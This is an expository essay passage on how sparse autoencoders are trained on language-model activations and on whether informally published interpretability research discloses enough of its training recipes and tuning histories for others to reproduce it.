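# Publishing sparse autoencoder research as posts, and whether others can reproduce the training methods

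## What a sparse autoencoder training recipe is and where such recipes are published

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the larger network computes as it processes text. The individual positions in these lists, called neurons, often don't correspond to anything a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction will track one recognizable thing. A feature is one of these directions together with its value on a given input. The full set of features an SAE has learned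 is its dictionary.

Researchers usually train SAEs because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons of modern models are mostly readable as they stand. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published their results as an interactive article on the company's website. Much of the later advice on training SAEs appeared the same way, or in short notes and forum posts.

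### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ holds learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets most features stay silent on most inputs. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value:

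$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to lower a loss, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Minimizing the squared error pushes the copy $\hat{x}$ toward the original, while minimizing the summed feature activations pushes them toward small values and, for most features, exactly zero. The sparsity coefficient λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At λ = 0 nothing discourages the SAE from using hundreds of features on every word, and if λ is high enough, the SAE gets the lowest loss by switching every feature off and outputting the constant $b_d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same basic loss, with α in place of λ. Both groups also held the learned directions at length one, because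 otherwise an SAE could shrink the penalty without changing the copy by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

Even a loss this short is easy to copy incorrectly. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the elements of the vector but sum the penalty over features. Their layer has 512 neurons, so a reader who summed both would give the error 512 times as much weight at the same λ.

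### What else goes into a recipe

A training recipe is everything needed to train an SAE, and the loss is only one line of it. λ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses and the network does not learn, and there are many more:

- The activations: which model, which layer, how much text, in what order, and whether to use the same data twice. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors for one to three passes; Bricken and colleagues used about 8 billion and repeated none.
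- The size of the dictionary, and whether the encoder and decoder share their weights.
- The rule that enforces sparsity. Besides the λ penalty, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) lists TopK and BatchTopK, which keep only the largest activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.
- The starting values. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends starting each feature from a noisy copy of a real activation vector. On the team's largest SAE, with 524,000 features, this cut the number of active features by about 17% and the error by about 4%.
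- The learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, and any schedule by which these change.
- The treatment of dead features, which have stopped activating on any input and so waste capacity. Here even the definition is a setting. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as dead after 10 million activations without use, while the rule in the October 2023 article works out at about 100 million.

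A wrong choice can do lasting damage because a dead feature contributes nothing to the output, so training has no gradient with which to change its encoder weights. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used identical settings on two models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

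Their explanation is geometric. Suppose one position in the activations always sits near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1 around zero. A feature whose starting weight on that position happens to be +0.01 gets a constant boost of 10 and fires on everything. A feature that starts at −0.01 gets −10 and never fires at all. Simon and colleagues measure the problem as γ, the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of the typical variation around it, and derive the share of features that ReLU silences before training has begun:

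$$P = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1, the formula gives one dead feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the AlphaFold3 value, 39% of features are dead, and the TopK rule leaves even more dead because it selects the few features with the largest constant boost for every input.

The remedy is to start $b_d$ at the center of the activations instead of at zero, which changes only one entry in the recipe. On ESM3, another protein model, this cut the share of features that were dead at the start from 83% to almost zero. It is not always enough, since 73% of features on the genomic model Evo 1 still began dead. A high learning rate or a heavy sparsity penalty can also kill features later. Simon and colleagues note that earlier SAE work used centering inconsistently and did not clearly explain when it matters.

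A dictionary can also contain many features that still fire but are useless. Bricken and colleagues found that many of their runs had an ultra-low-density cluster, a group of features that fire extremely rarely, in one example on about one word-piece in 10 million. They could identify a meaning for almost none of these features. A researcher who tracks only the number of dead features will miss them.

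### Why researchers tune by eye

Researchers can't choose an SAE's sparsity coefficient λ by comparing losses on held-out data, as they could with most machine learning settings, because changing λ changes what the loss measures. Reconstruction error alone doesn't work either, because it favors λ = 0. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, with no sharp bend in the curve to indicate the best value.

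Bricken and colleagues looked for a substitute and wrote that they had found nothing satisfactory. They tried a measure of total information, but it sometimes gave better scores to runs with hundreds of features active at once. They relied instead on four guides: checking by hand whether features made sense, the number of live features and how often each fired, the reconstruction error, and toy models in which they knew the true answer. Automated grading can also mislead. When they had a language model write explanations of features and then tested how well the explanations predicted activations, features from a transformer with randomized weights got a higher median score than features from the real one. Many of the random network's features fired on just one token (a word or piece of a word), which made them easy to explain but not very interesting.

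The problem remained after that article. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading SAE into one layer of a language model typically made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people missed this because papers report the damage on a scale that makes it look small. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

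Researchers do part of the tuning by scrolling through features and judging that one run looks better than another. A recipe is therefore different from its tuning history, which records the settings researchers tried and rejected and the rule they used to choose among them. A recipe can be complete without that history. Bricken and colleagues say in their statement of contributions that it is hard to convey how much work the two lead authors put into iterating on algorithms and hyperparameters.

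When a paper does report how its training recipe was developed, it may do so in a single sentence. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) mentions that an SAE with the λ-style penalty was tried first and that dead features were harder to control with it, but not how many runs it took to find this out. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) gives more detail. It reports a grid of three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, and a choice made at the point where extra features stopped improving accuracy much. A fuller account would also include ablations, in which the researcher removes one part of the recipe and retrains to see what that part contributed.

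### Reproduction and replication

Reproducing a result means getting it again from the original code and data. Cunningham and colleagues linked their code for this purpose. Replicating a result means getting it again from an independent implementation or on a different model. Nanda did this when he trained an SAE on another one-layer language model and reported that the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* seemed to hold. Someone with working code can reproduce a result without understanding the recipe, but they need to know which details matter to replicate it.

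"The same result" is harder to define for an SAE, because training starts from random numbers. In the clinical study, only 21% of features recurred across three random seeds, compared with the 30% it cites for language models. Individual features can be much more stable. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers from different seeds and found an Arabic-script feature in each, with a correlation of 0.91 between them, but they had picked that feature because it was easy to analyze. A rerun can't be expected to produce the same dictionary, so a sensible test of a recipe compares overall properties such as reconstruction error, the share of dead features and the share of features that people can interpret.

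### Where recipes appear

Five channels carry most of this work, and they differ a good deal in who looks at a text before the public does.

| Channel | Who checks it | How soon it appears | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive web article | Colleagues, and outside readers whom the authors invite | When the authors choose | The publisher can edit the page |
| Circuits Updates | Colleagues, often with a named editor | When the team chooses | The publisher can edit the page |
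| Alignment Forum or LessWrong post | Readers, in public comments; the Forum also screens non-members | At once on LessWrong; within three days on the Forum for non-members | The author can edit the post |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators, for topic and form but not correctness | Usually within days | Authors can add versions; the old ones stay public |
| Peer-reviewed conference paper | Independent reviewers | After months | The proceedings version normally stays fixed |

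Web articles have the advantage of space. Bricken and colleagues used theirs to let readers browse the features of 90 dictionaries, which matters because inspecting features is part of the evidence in this field. They also invited outside researchers to comment and published the comments, including Nanda's replication, below the article.

Circuits Updates are Anthropic's short notes on the same website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team opens them by asking readers to treat them like remarks from a colleague "sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab ...", rather than like a mature paper. It adds that some of the points are minor ones it will probably never write up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) already included this wording, and discussed dictionary learning more than four months before the October article. RSS Parrot's *Transformer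 Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists eight updates in 2024 and seven in 2025. The notes can change after publication. Ten days after the note on starting values came out, its authors added a dated edit thanking a reader for pointing them to earlier work on the same idea.

LessWrong is a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum is a smaller site for AI alignment research that shares posts with it. About 50 to 100 members can post to the Forum without review and promote other people's posts, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Everyone else's submissions appear on LessWrong immediately while they wait for a decision, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, and rejections include at least one sentence of explanation. Large labs also post there, including Google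 DeepMind, whose interpretability team shares progress updates such as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six others, from December 2025.

One project is often published in several places. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described SAEs trained on the average activations of a whole conversation turn instead of on single tokens. The note has the lab-meeting request at the top and an internal editor's name beside the authors'. It gives the model, the layer, the dataset and two test results. A language-model judge preferred the new features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking that turn out of ten (74% against 95%). For the rest, the note refers readers to a full paper. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives the BatchTopK rule, the 32,768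 features, the 128 active at a time and the training time of about an hour and a half on four processors.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved away from decomposing whole models into components, the research program this format developed alongside, and toward nearer-term safety work. The format is still in use, though. In October, a note on a different technique in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) opened with the same request and linked to a LessWrong post, code and trained weights.

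### The dispute

Some researchers hold that informal publication sped the field up, because outsiders could start from half-finished results that a conventional paper would have delayed or left out. Others hold that it shifted work onto newcomers, who received all or part of a recipe without its tuning history and had to repeat searches that the original researchers had already done in private. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) is closer to the second view, since it calls for guidelines developed through continuous collaborative reviewing. The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much a lab owes to outside readers. They also disagree about facts: how much the posts disclosed, how much of the repeated tuning a fuller account would have prevented, and whether researchers would have published that account if their only choices had been a proper paper or nothing.

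## The case for publishing quickly and informally

The argument for informal publication is older than SAEs. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who later helped lead the work behind Anthropic's October 2023 article, made an early version of it in 2017. It now covers both quick notes that share unfinished results and web pages, built slowly and carefully, that let readers explore finished ones.

### From research debt to self-publication

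Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compared learning a research field to climbing a mountain that earlier researchers had kept making taller without building any paths. They called the missing work of explanation research debt. If each of N researchers spends effort a on explaining their own ideas and effort b on understanding each colleague's, the effort per person grows as a + bN, so in a large field a little more work on explaining saves much more work on understanding. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total.

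In a footnote, Olah and Carter add that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, often because the better version isn't traditionally publishable. This is a reason to create places where people can publish it. Researchers who want to see tuning histories make a similar complaint. If a record of rejected settings took a week to write and saved ten readers two days each, it would be worth writing because it would save more time than it took. Olah and Carter accept that young ideas go through a stage of research debt, but they object to researchers leaving them there, so they aren't defending rough notes as such.

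The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal of interactive machine learning articles. Distill (2018) saw its main service as "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts", but by 2021 its editors no longer believed that this required a journal. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a one-year break that might become permanent. The editors had concluded that open-minded institutions took good web articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones remained unconvinced. Volunteers had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a submission that they might then have to reject, and several had burned out.

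They now thought most authors should publish their own work. "Self-publication can move very fast," they wrote, and it lets authors choose the format. They also thought authors got better feedback by asking colleagues than waiting for official reviewers, because the authors had a reason to hurry and the colleagues were trying to help someone they knew.

Distill's editors accepted that peer review can stop results that don't reproduce, save readers from weak papers, and give feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask. They doubted that it did these things efficiently, based on Distill's experiment with discussion articles, in which other researchers publicly debated a paper. They reported that reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper mattered to the field and readers would see the review as a contribution. This is testimony from people who ran a journal,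 and they give no count of the errors caught under either system. Olah had by then moved to Anthropic, and the first Transformer Circuits article came out that December.

### Shorter delay

The best-documented SAE case begins with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022. It demonstrated superposition in small networks and suggested using dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to recover the overlapping features. Before the end of the year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried this at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they said they were sharing their observations "quickly so that others can begin to extract the features used by neural networks" and warned readers not to expect a polished research product.

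They had built artificial activations out of known features, so they could check directly whether an SAE recovered them. Their score was the mean max cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(g_i, d_j)$$

The score is the average, over all true features $g_i$, of the similarity between $g_i$ and the closest learned direction $d_j$. A score of 1 means that the SAE found every true feature. Recovery was best with the sparsity coefficient λ between about 0.03 and 0.3. Larger dictionaries needed a larger λ, so a researcher could not tune the two separately. The results on a small language model looked so different that the group wanted to run more experiments to explain them, but it published first.

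The next steps came through several channels:

- On April 30, 2023, Sharkey (2023), in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, linked to a set of slides and called the update "very small and scrappy". The slides, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, covered work done mainly in January and February.
- In May, Anthropic said that its team was now concentrating on dictionary learning, and used MMCS to score its own toy experiments. It thanked Sharkey's group for comments. It was still unsure about SAEs in particular, which it had found "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters" than older methods.
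- Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith replicated the toy results and shared their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. Robert Huben also replicated part of the work. Smith then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model, and Cunningham used automated scoring to show that the resulting features were easier to interpret than neurons.
- In September, Cunningham, Smith and Huben released a preprint with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey. Anthropic's article followed on October 4.

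About a year after *Toy Models*, two groups had working SAEs on language models. By then, three people who had started by replicating Sharkey's report had become Sharkey's coauthors. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. Later researchers have treated the forum post much like a paper. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites it in its opening sentence, alongside *Toy Models* and the two papers from autumn 2023.

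Sharkey's group probably shared its results sooner by posting them informally than it would have by writing a full paper. Preprints are quick too, and readers had the results of Cunningham and colleagues about eight months before the peer-reviewed version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. But a preprint only removes the wait after a paper is written, and Sharkey's group didn't have a paper yet. It had a clean toy result and a puzzling one on real data. Even ten slides of follow-up came out about two months after most of the work was done.

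We can only guess how much longer the rest of the field would have waited. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic commented on the interim report before it came out, so Anthropic could have learned of the idea without a public post. Cunningham and Smith's replication is better evidence that publishing the report mattered, although they too could ask Sharkey questions. They posted the replication only after the April slides, more than four months after the report. Public uptake was slow at first, but they finished their own preprint only a few months after replicating the result.

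### A lower bar for partial and negative results

Before applying dictionary learning to language models, Anthropic's researchers tried it on tiny networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test dataset. They thought this would be easier, but it was harder than they expected, and they gave up. Adam Jermyn, Adly Templeton and three colleagues described the attempt in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, at least three months after the team had moved on.

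The networks had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many features looked sensible, each responding to one way of drawing a particular digit. The team had hoped to reach a point where adding more features barely reduced the reconstruction error, which would have suggested that it had found the real features, but it found no such point. Reconstructing the activations well required either about as many features as there were images or many features active on each image. The features might have been just clusters of similar drawings.

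Google DeepMind's interpretability team copied the format that April. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) covered work that the team thought would interest others but which "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper", including early steps, replications and failures. The team expected "to be wrong about at least some of the things in here".

One of the failures concerned toy models like Sharkey's. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith reported that SAEs on toy data show an obvious cliff at the true number of features, as they had in the interim report, but that the team had never seen one as clean in a language model. SAEs on toy data also usually worked without the special treatment for dead features that SAEs on real models tend to need. Smith then tried Tracr, a library that compiles programs into transformers,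 and also ran into trouble. A compiled model does only one thing, so there is little benefit to overlapping its features. Smith wrote this up "to help avoid wasted effort".

The claim that informal posts release work that would otherwise go unpublished is better supported than the claim about speed, because the teams themselves describe the alternative. Google DeepMind said its snippets had not met its bar for a paper, and Anthropic's team said it never expected to turn some of its notes into papers. Teams have also used the format to publish large negative results, as in "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research", a later entry in Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*.

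Publishing informally also lets through ideas that don't last. In May 2023, Anthropic proposed choosing the number of features by measuring how much information was needed to store the dictionary and the feature values. This gave the correct number on synthetic data, but by October the team had given up on the measure, leaving anyone who had adopted it with an abandoned method. Some of the training advice from early 2024 lasted an even shorter time. Defenders can reply that readers had fair warning, because Anthropic described the May experiments as initial and said the exact measure would probably change.

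I find a negative result harder to defend when it comes without its settings. The MNIST note mentions scans over hyperparameters "with a variety of algorithms", but doesn't name the algorithms or list the settings. A student who wants to try again can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the hyperparameters were poorly tuned. They do learn that a capable team tried and got stuck, which they wouldn't know if the team had published nothing. Lewis Smith's account of the toy models is more useful because it gives reasons that a reader can judge without rerunning anything.

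### Comments in the open

Self-published work still gets reviewed. Bricken and colleagues thank 15 people for detailed comments on their article, and a conference would be unlikely to find reviewers who knew the subject as well. Four of the 15, Cunningham, Ewart, Huben and Logan Smith, co-wrote the rival preprint. Another was Bruno Olshausen, whose 1996 work with David Field is one of the starting points of sparse coding.

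The comments below the article, including Nanda's replication, follow the model of Distill's discussion articles. Readers can easily miss a comment that arrives months after publication, so Anthropic began listing new comments in its updates. The May 2023 digest listed comments on four earlier articles, and the January 2024 digest listed those on the October article.

Forum posts are open to a wider group, and their defenders value the conversation as well as the speed. One commenter on Google DeepMind's April 2024 post called such updates "very useful for organizing work in this space". Public comments can also suggest new experiments, as an exchange below the same post shows. Lewis Smith had described discarding an SAE's encoder and instead searching for the combination of learned directions that best rebuilt each input's activations, which gave more accurate reconstructions. A reader suspected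 that the gain came from meaningless adjustments to weakly active features, and proposed a test.

The team replied that it had already run a relevant comparison. It had kept the encoder's choice of features and improved only their values, and the full search still did better. The team also acknowledged that nobody had checked systematically whether the new choices were easier to interpret, because that would take too long. Other readers could now see a control experiment and a gap in the evidence. But the team also conceded that the post might have left out too much detail, which is what critics of the format complain about.

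Conference reviewers can recommend rejection unless researchers add a missing experiment, while a blogger can ignore a commenter who asks for one. The team also invited the comments on the October article from researchers with whom it had already discussed its early results. Someone without those connections might get a fairer hearing from a reviewer who doesn't know their name, and Distill's editors granted that double-blind review may help with this. But they argued that official reviewers are often badly overcommitted and have little reason to look hard at a routine paper. Their argument seems right for work that many people already care about, but an obscure post may get no comments, while a conference assigns someone to read each submission.

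### Features that readers can inspect

Printed papers usually illustrate a feature with the few inputs that activate it most. This can mislead, because the inputs that activate it less strongly may be much more mixed. For the Arabic-script feature in the October 2023 article, 98% of tokens are Arabic script when the activation is above 5, but only 25% are when the feature is barely active. Across all the tokens that activate it, 81% are Arabic script.

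In the article's browser, readers can look at examples from the whole range for any feature in the 90 dictionaries. They can also see which next words a feature makes more likely and how switching it off changes the model's predictions. A second view shows every feature active on each token of 25 sample texts.

Readers can also use the browser to check whether the chosen examples are representative. Bricken and colleagues hand-picked the features in their case studies. In their broader test of interpretability, a single author scored 412 ranges of activation across 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The test left out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features because they were dead or fired extremely rarely. A skeptical reader can sort the features at random in the browser and repeat the test, which a static figure doesn't allow.

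Looking at features is still a weak test, since people are good at finding patterns in noise. Bricken and colleagues partly addressed this by also letting readers browse the features of their randomized transformer. They could make little sense of these features, apart from the single-token ones, and invited readers to check. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* later reported that standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. Readers couldn't have established this by browsing, because it required new training runs on other models.

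Pages like this are also slow to make. Distill's editors had said that the main obstacle to interactive articles was the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills they require. At Anthropic, Brian Chen built the browser with Carter's help to replace a much earlier version. A student working alone could publish a note like Sharkey's in an afternoon but would struggle to match the October article.

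The browser gives readers little information about training. Its dictionaries differ in size and in λ, so readers can compare the effects of those two settings. For instance, the main dictionary preserves 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, while one with 131,072 features and a low λ preserves 94.5%. But a reader who finds a bad feature can't tell whether the learning rate, the data or the treatment of dead features caused it. Bricken and colleagues describe those choices in an appendix, in rough order of importance. They offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for each choice rather than rigorous ablations, because they had made the changes at different times and the changes can affect one another.

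## The case for full methods sections

Readers who want to know what happened at the settings Anthropic's team rejected have to rerun the experiments or ask someone who worked on them. Critics of informal publication think the team could have spared readers much of this work by writing more down.

### What researchers know but don't publish

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper by Michael Lan and six colleagues, covers all research into what neural networks compute internally, including SAE research. Lan and colleagues use the term meta-knowledge for useful information about papers that the papers leave out, such as critiques, small negative results, replications and follow-up experiments too minor to publish. They think researchers already produce plenty of it in forum comments, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, but that it is "buried, scattered,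 and not dispersed efficiently". It reaches only people who follow the right researchers or write to them.

One example from Lan and colleagues is a well-known account of how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence received something. In a LessWrong comment, a researcher retested the account with causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that should be irrelevant if the account is correct and checks whether the model's behavior changes. With those activations replaced, the model kept only a fraction of its original preference for the right name, and the commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues point out that somebody may have settled the question since, but a reader of the comment has no easy way to find out.

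Another example is the argument on Twitter over the 2025 paper on SAEs trained on randomized transformers. One reply, by the researcher Samuel Marks, begins, "In fact, this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* also noted that researchers had been training SAEs on random weights since Anthropic's 2023 article. The 2023 experiment was public, but a newcomer might have needed to find the right thread to connect it with the new paper.

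Neither example is about how to train an SAE, but Anthropic has also spread its training advice over several documents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. It gave a brief overview of the method and referred readers to the previous month's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a more informal document, for the details.

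### A platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a website to supplement peer review. They don't think peer review is enough by itself, and they open with two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other as an example. Researchers would post any result, however partial, in a repository with its code. Others could comment at any time, even on a single plot, or copy an unfinished experiment and continue it. The site would credit each contributor, so a student could build a public record of reviews and replications. When the same advice kept coming up, users would turn it into a proposed guideline and debate the evidence for it.

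The most useful feature for somebody training an SAE would be a search across studies for particular experiments and their variations, including hyperparameter sweeps. Lan and colleagues also sketch standards for the models that researchers use as shared references. These would require hyperparameters, training logs, random seeds, saved versions of the weights, and the origin of the data.

They say the plan needs users, and they haven't recruited any yet. It also depends on people with tuning histories choosing to upload them. Public credit for a failed sweep would probably mean more to a student looking for a job than to an employee of a large lab.

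Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology that SAE researchers could follow without a new website. Microarrays are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In 2001, a group of biologists published MIAME, a standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report for others to interpret, reproduce and compare microarray experiments. Lan and colleagues don't say how much MIAME improved reproducibility, so it is better evidence that a field can agree on such a list than that the list works. But MIAME is a good model for SAEs because it is a standard for reporting. Researchers could use a similar list to report which values of λ they tried, while still choosing those values themselves.

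### Criticism from inside and outside the field

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has criticized the field's standards of evidence in a series of forum posts. On May 5, 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. In *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*, Casper (2024) judged that that paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had achieved three of the ten. Casper praised its experiments but objected that it relied on cherry-picked examples, omitted earlier work on misleading interpretations, and didn't compare SAEs with other ways of changing a model's behavior. Casper wrote that peer review normally catches such problems and that Anthropic doesn't take part in it.

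Casper gave the paper a score of −0.74, which means only that Casper counted three achievements after expecting 3.74. The complaints are mostly about evaluation, so a full list of training settings wouldn't have answered them, though a rule for choosing examples, stated in advance, would have answered one. A commenter replied that independent researchers could run the missing tests but couldn't repeat the work at Anthropic's scale. This is a fair defense of Anthropic's priorities, but it also makes a detailed record of the large runs more valuable, since few readers can redo them.

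Casper had earlier complained, in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), that the AI safety community reads too little outside work. Casper argued that the community had renamed existing problems, and that much of its work on superposition overlapped with research on "entanglement" going back to about 2012. Casper had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. Some commenters thanked Casper for the references. Others thought the charge of reinvention was too strong, and one argued that reframing an old idea can be valuable.

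Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give a similar account from the perspective of academic language research. Until mid-2023, they write, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invite-only workshops. These researchers may have assumed that academics stayed off the forums because they weren't interested, but many academics didn't know the community existed. After the community began publishing at conferences, academics complained on social media that it was reinventing their tools.

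Newcomers could have learned from the older field's work on probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain information such as a word's part of speech. By 2018, language researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. SAE researchers later argued over much the same problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't estimate how much work the divide between the two communities duplicated, and their evidence for the complaints is mostly tweets. They also credit the newer community with making interpretability popular.

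David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people in the non-academic safety community why they didn't write for machine learning venues. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, lists the answers from his 2023 LessWrong post: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write such papers, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The last answer is the most relevant to tuning histories, because a team whose whole audience already works with it has no reason to write down what everyone there remembers.

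### What a complete methods section would contain

For an SAE, a complete methods section would cover eight things:

- The final settings, including how the loss is scaled. The smallest λ that Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used was 0.012. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives 0.00008 for most of its SAEs, 150 times less. The two numbers aren't comparable unless the reader knows how each group averaged its loss and scaled its activations. Small steps in data handling belong here too. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, discard any activation vector more than ten times the reference size.
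- The ranges searched. *Aligned Training* (2026) lists four values of λ, from 0.025 to 0.07, and three dictionary sizes, all at one learning rate.
- The variants that failed, with their settings, which Anthropic's MNIST note left out.
- The selection rule, meaning the measurement or judgment by which the researchers picked the winner, and whether they fixed it before seeing the results.
- The random seeds, and how much the results varied between them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information an SAE needs for reconstruction. Somebody who only wants accurate reconstruction can therefore worry less about seeds than somebody who builds an argument on one feature.
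- The computing time, including abandoned runs. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports about 20 GPU-days "including preliminary experiments", where a GPU-day is one day on one of the processors used for this work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) puts the whole project at two to three times the runs it lists.
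- The evaluation: which text, which features, who judged them, and whether the examples are random or hand-picked.
- Ablations. Removing one part of a recipe can change the best value of λ, so a fair ablation needs some retuning as well as retraining.

Researchers can believe they have disclosed everything and still leave out their hyperparameter search. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks whether a paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) answers yes and lists "all training details": the model, layer, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dataset, context length, dictionary size relative to the activations, and sparsity levels. That is enough to rerun the final experiments, but the list doesn't include the rejected settings or how the final ones were chosen. NeurIPS also asks how authors chose their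 hyperparameters, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers by pointing to an appendix.

Researchers can publish much fuller records. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) comes with its code, a plan written before the experiments, saved weights, the master seed for all the randomness, and digital fingerprints that let readers check that they have regenerated the same data.

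### Why the rejected settings matter

Suppose a post recommends a learning rate of 0.0004. If its authors tried 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0004, the best value was the highest they tried, and a reader should try higher ones. If they also tried 0.0008 and most of the features died, the reader should stay with 0.0004. If everything from 0.0001 to 0.001 worked equally well, the reader can ignore the learning rate and tune λ instead. The post recommends the same value in all three cases, so the reader needs the tuning history to know what to do on a new model.

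The number of attempts also affects how far to trust the result. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) measured absorption, a fault in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. For one common type of SAE, absorption was 0.19, with a margin of error of 0.024 over five runs, which implies that single runs typically differ from the average by 0.02 or 0.03. If a team tried 60 equally good settings once each and reported the lowest score, that score would be around 0.14 through luck alone, because the best of 60 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations better than the mean. The team would then seem to have improved on an older method that it had run only once. A reader who knew about the 60 runs would ask for the best setting to be run again with new seeds.

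The rule for choosing a training recipe matters because measures of SAE quality often disagree. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a small training set, picking activations at random and picking ones as different from each other as possible. Random choice generally gave better reconstruction, but the varied set scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons. Two teams that prioritized different measures could run identical experiments and recommend opposite recipes, and a reader who saw only the recommendations wouldn't know why they differed.

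### The cost of repeating a search

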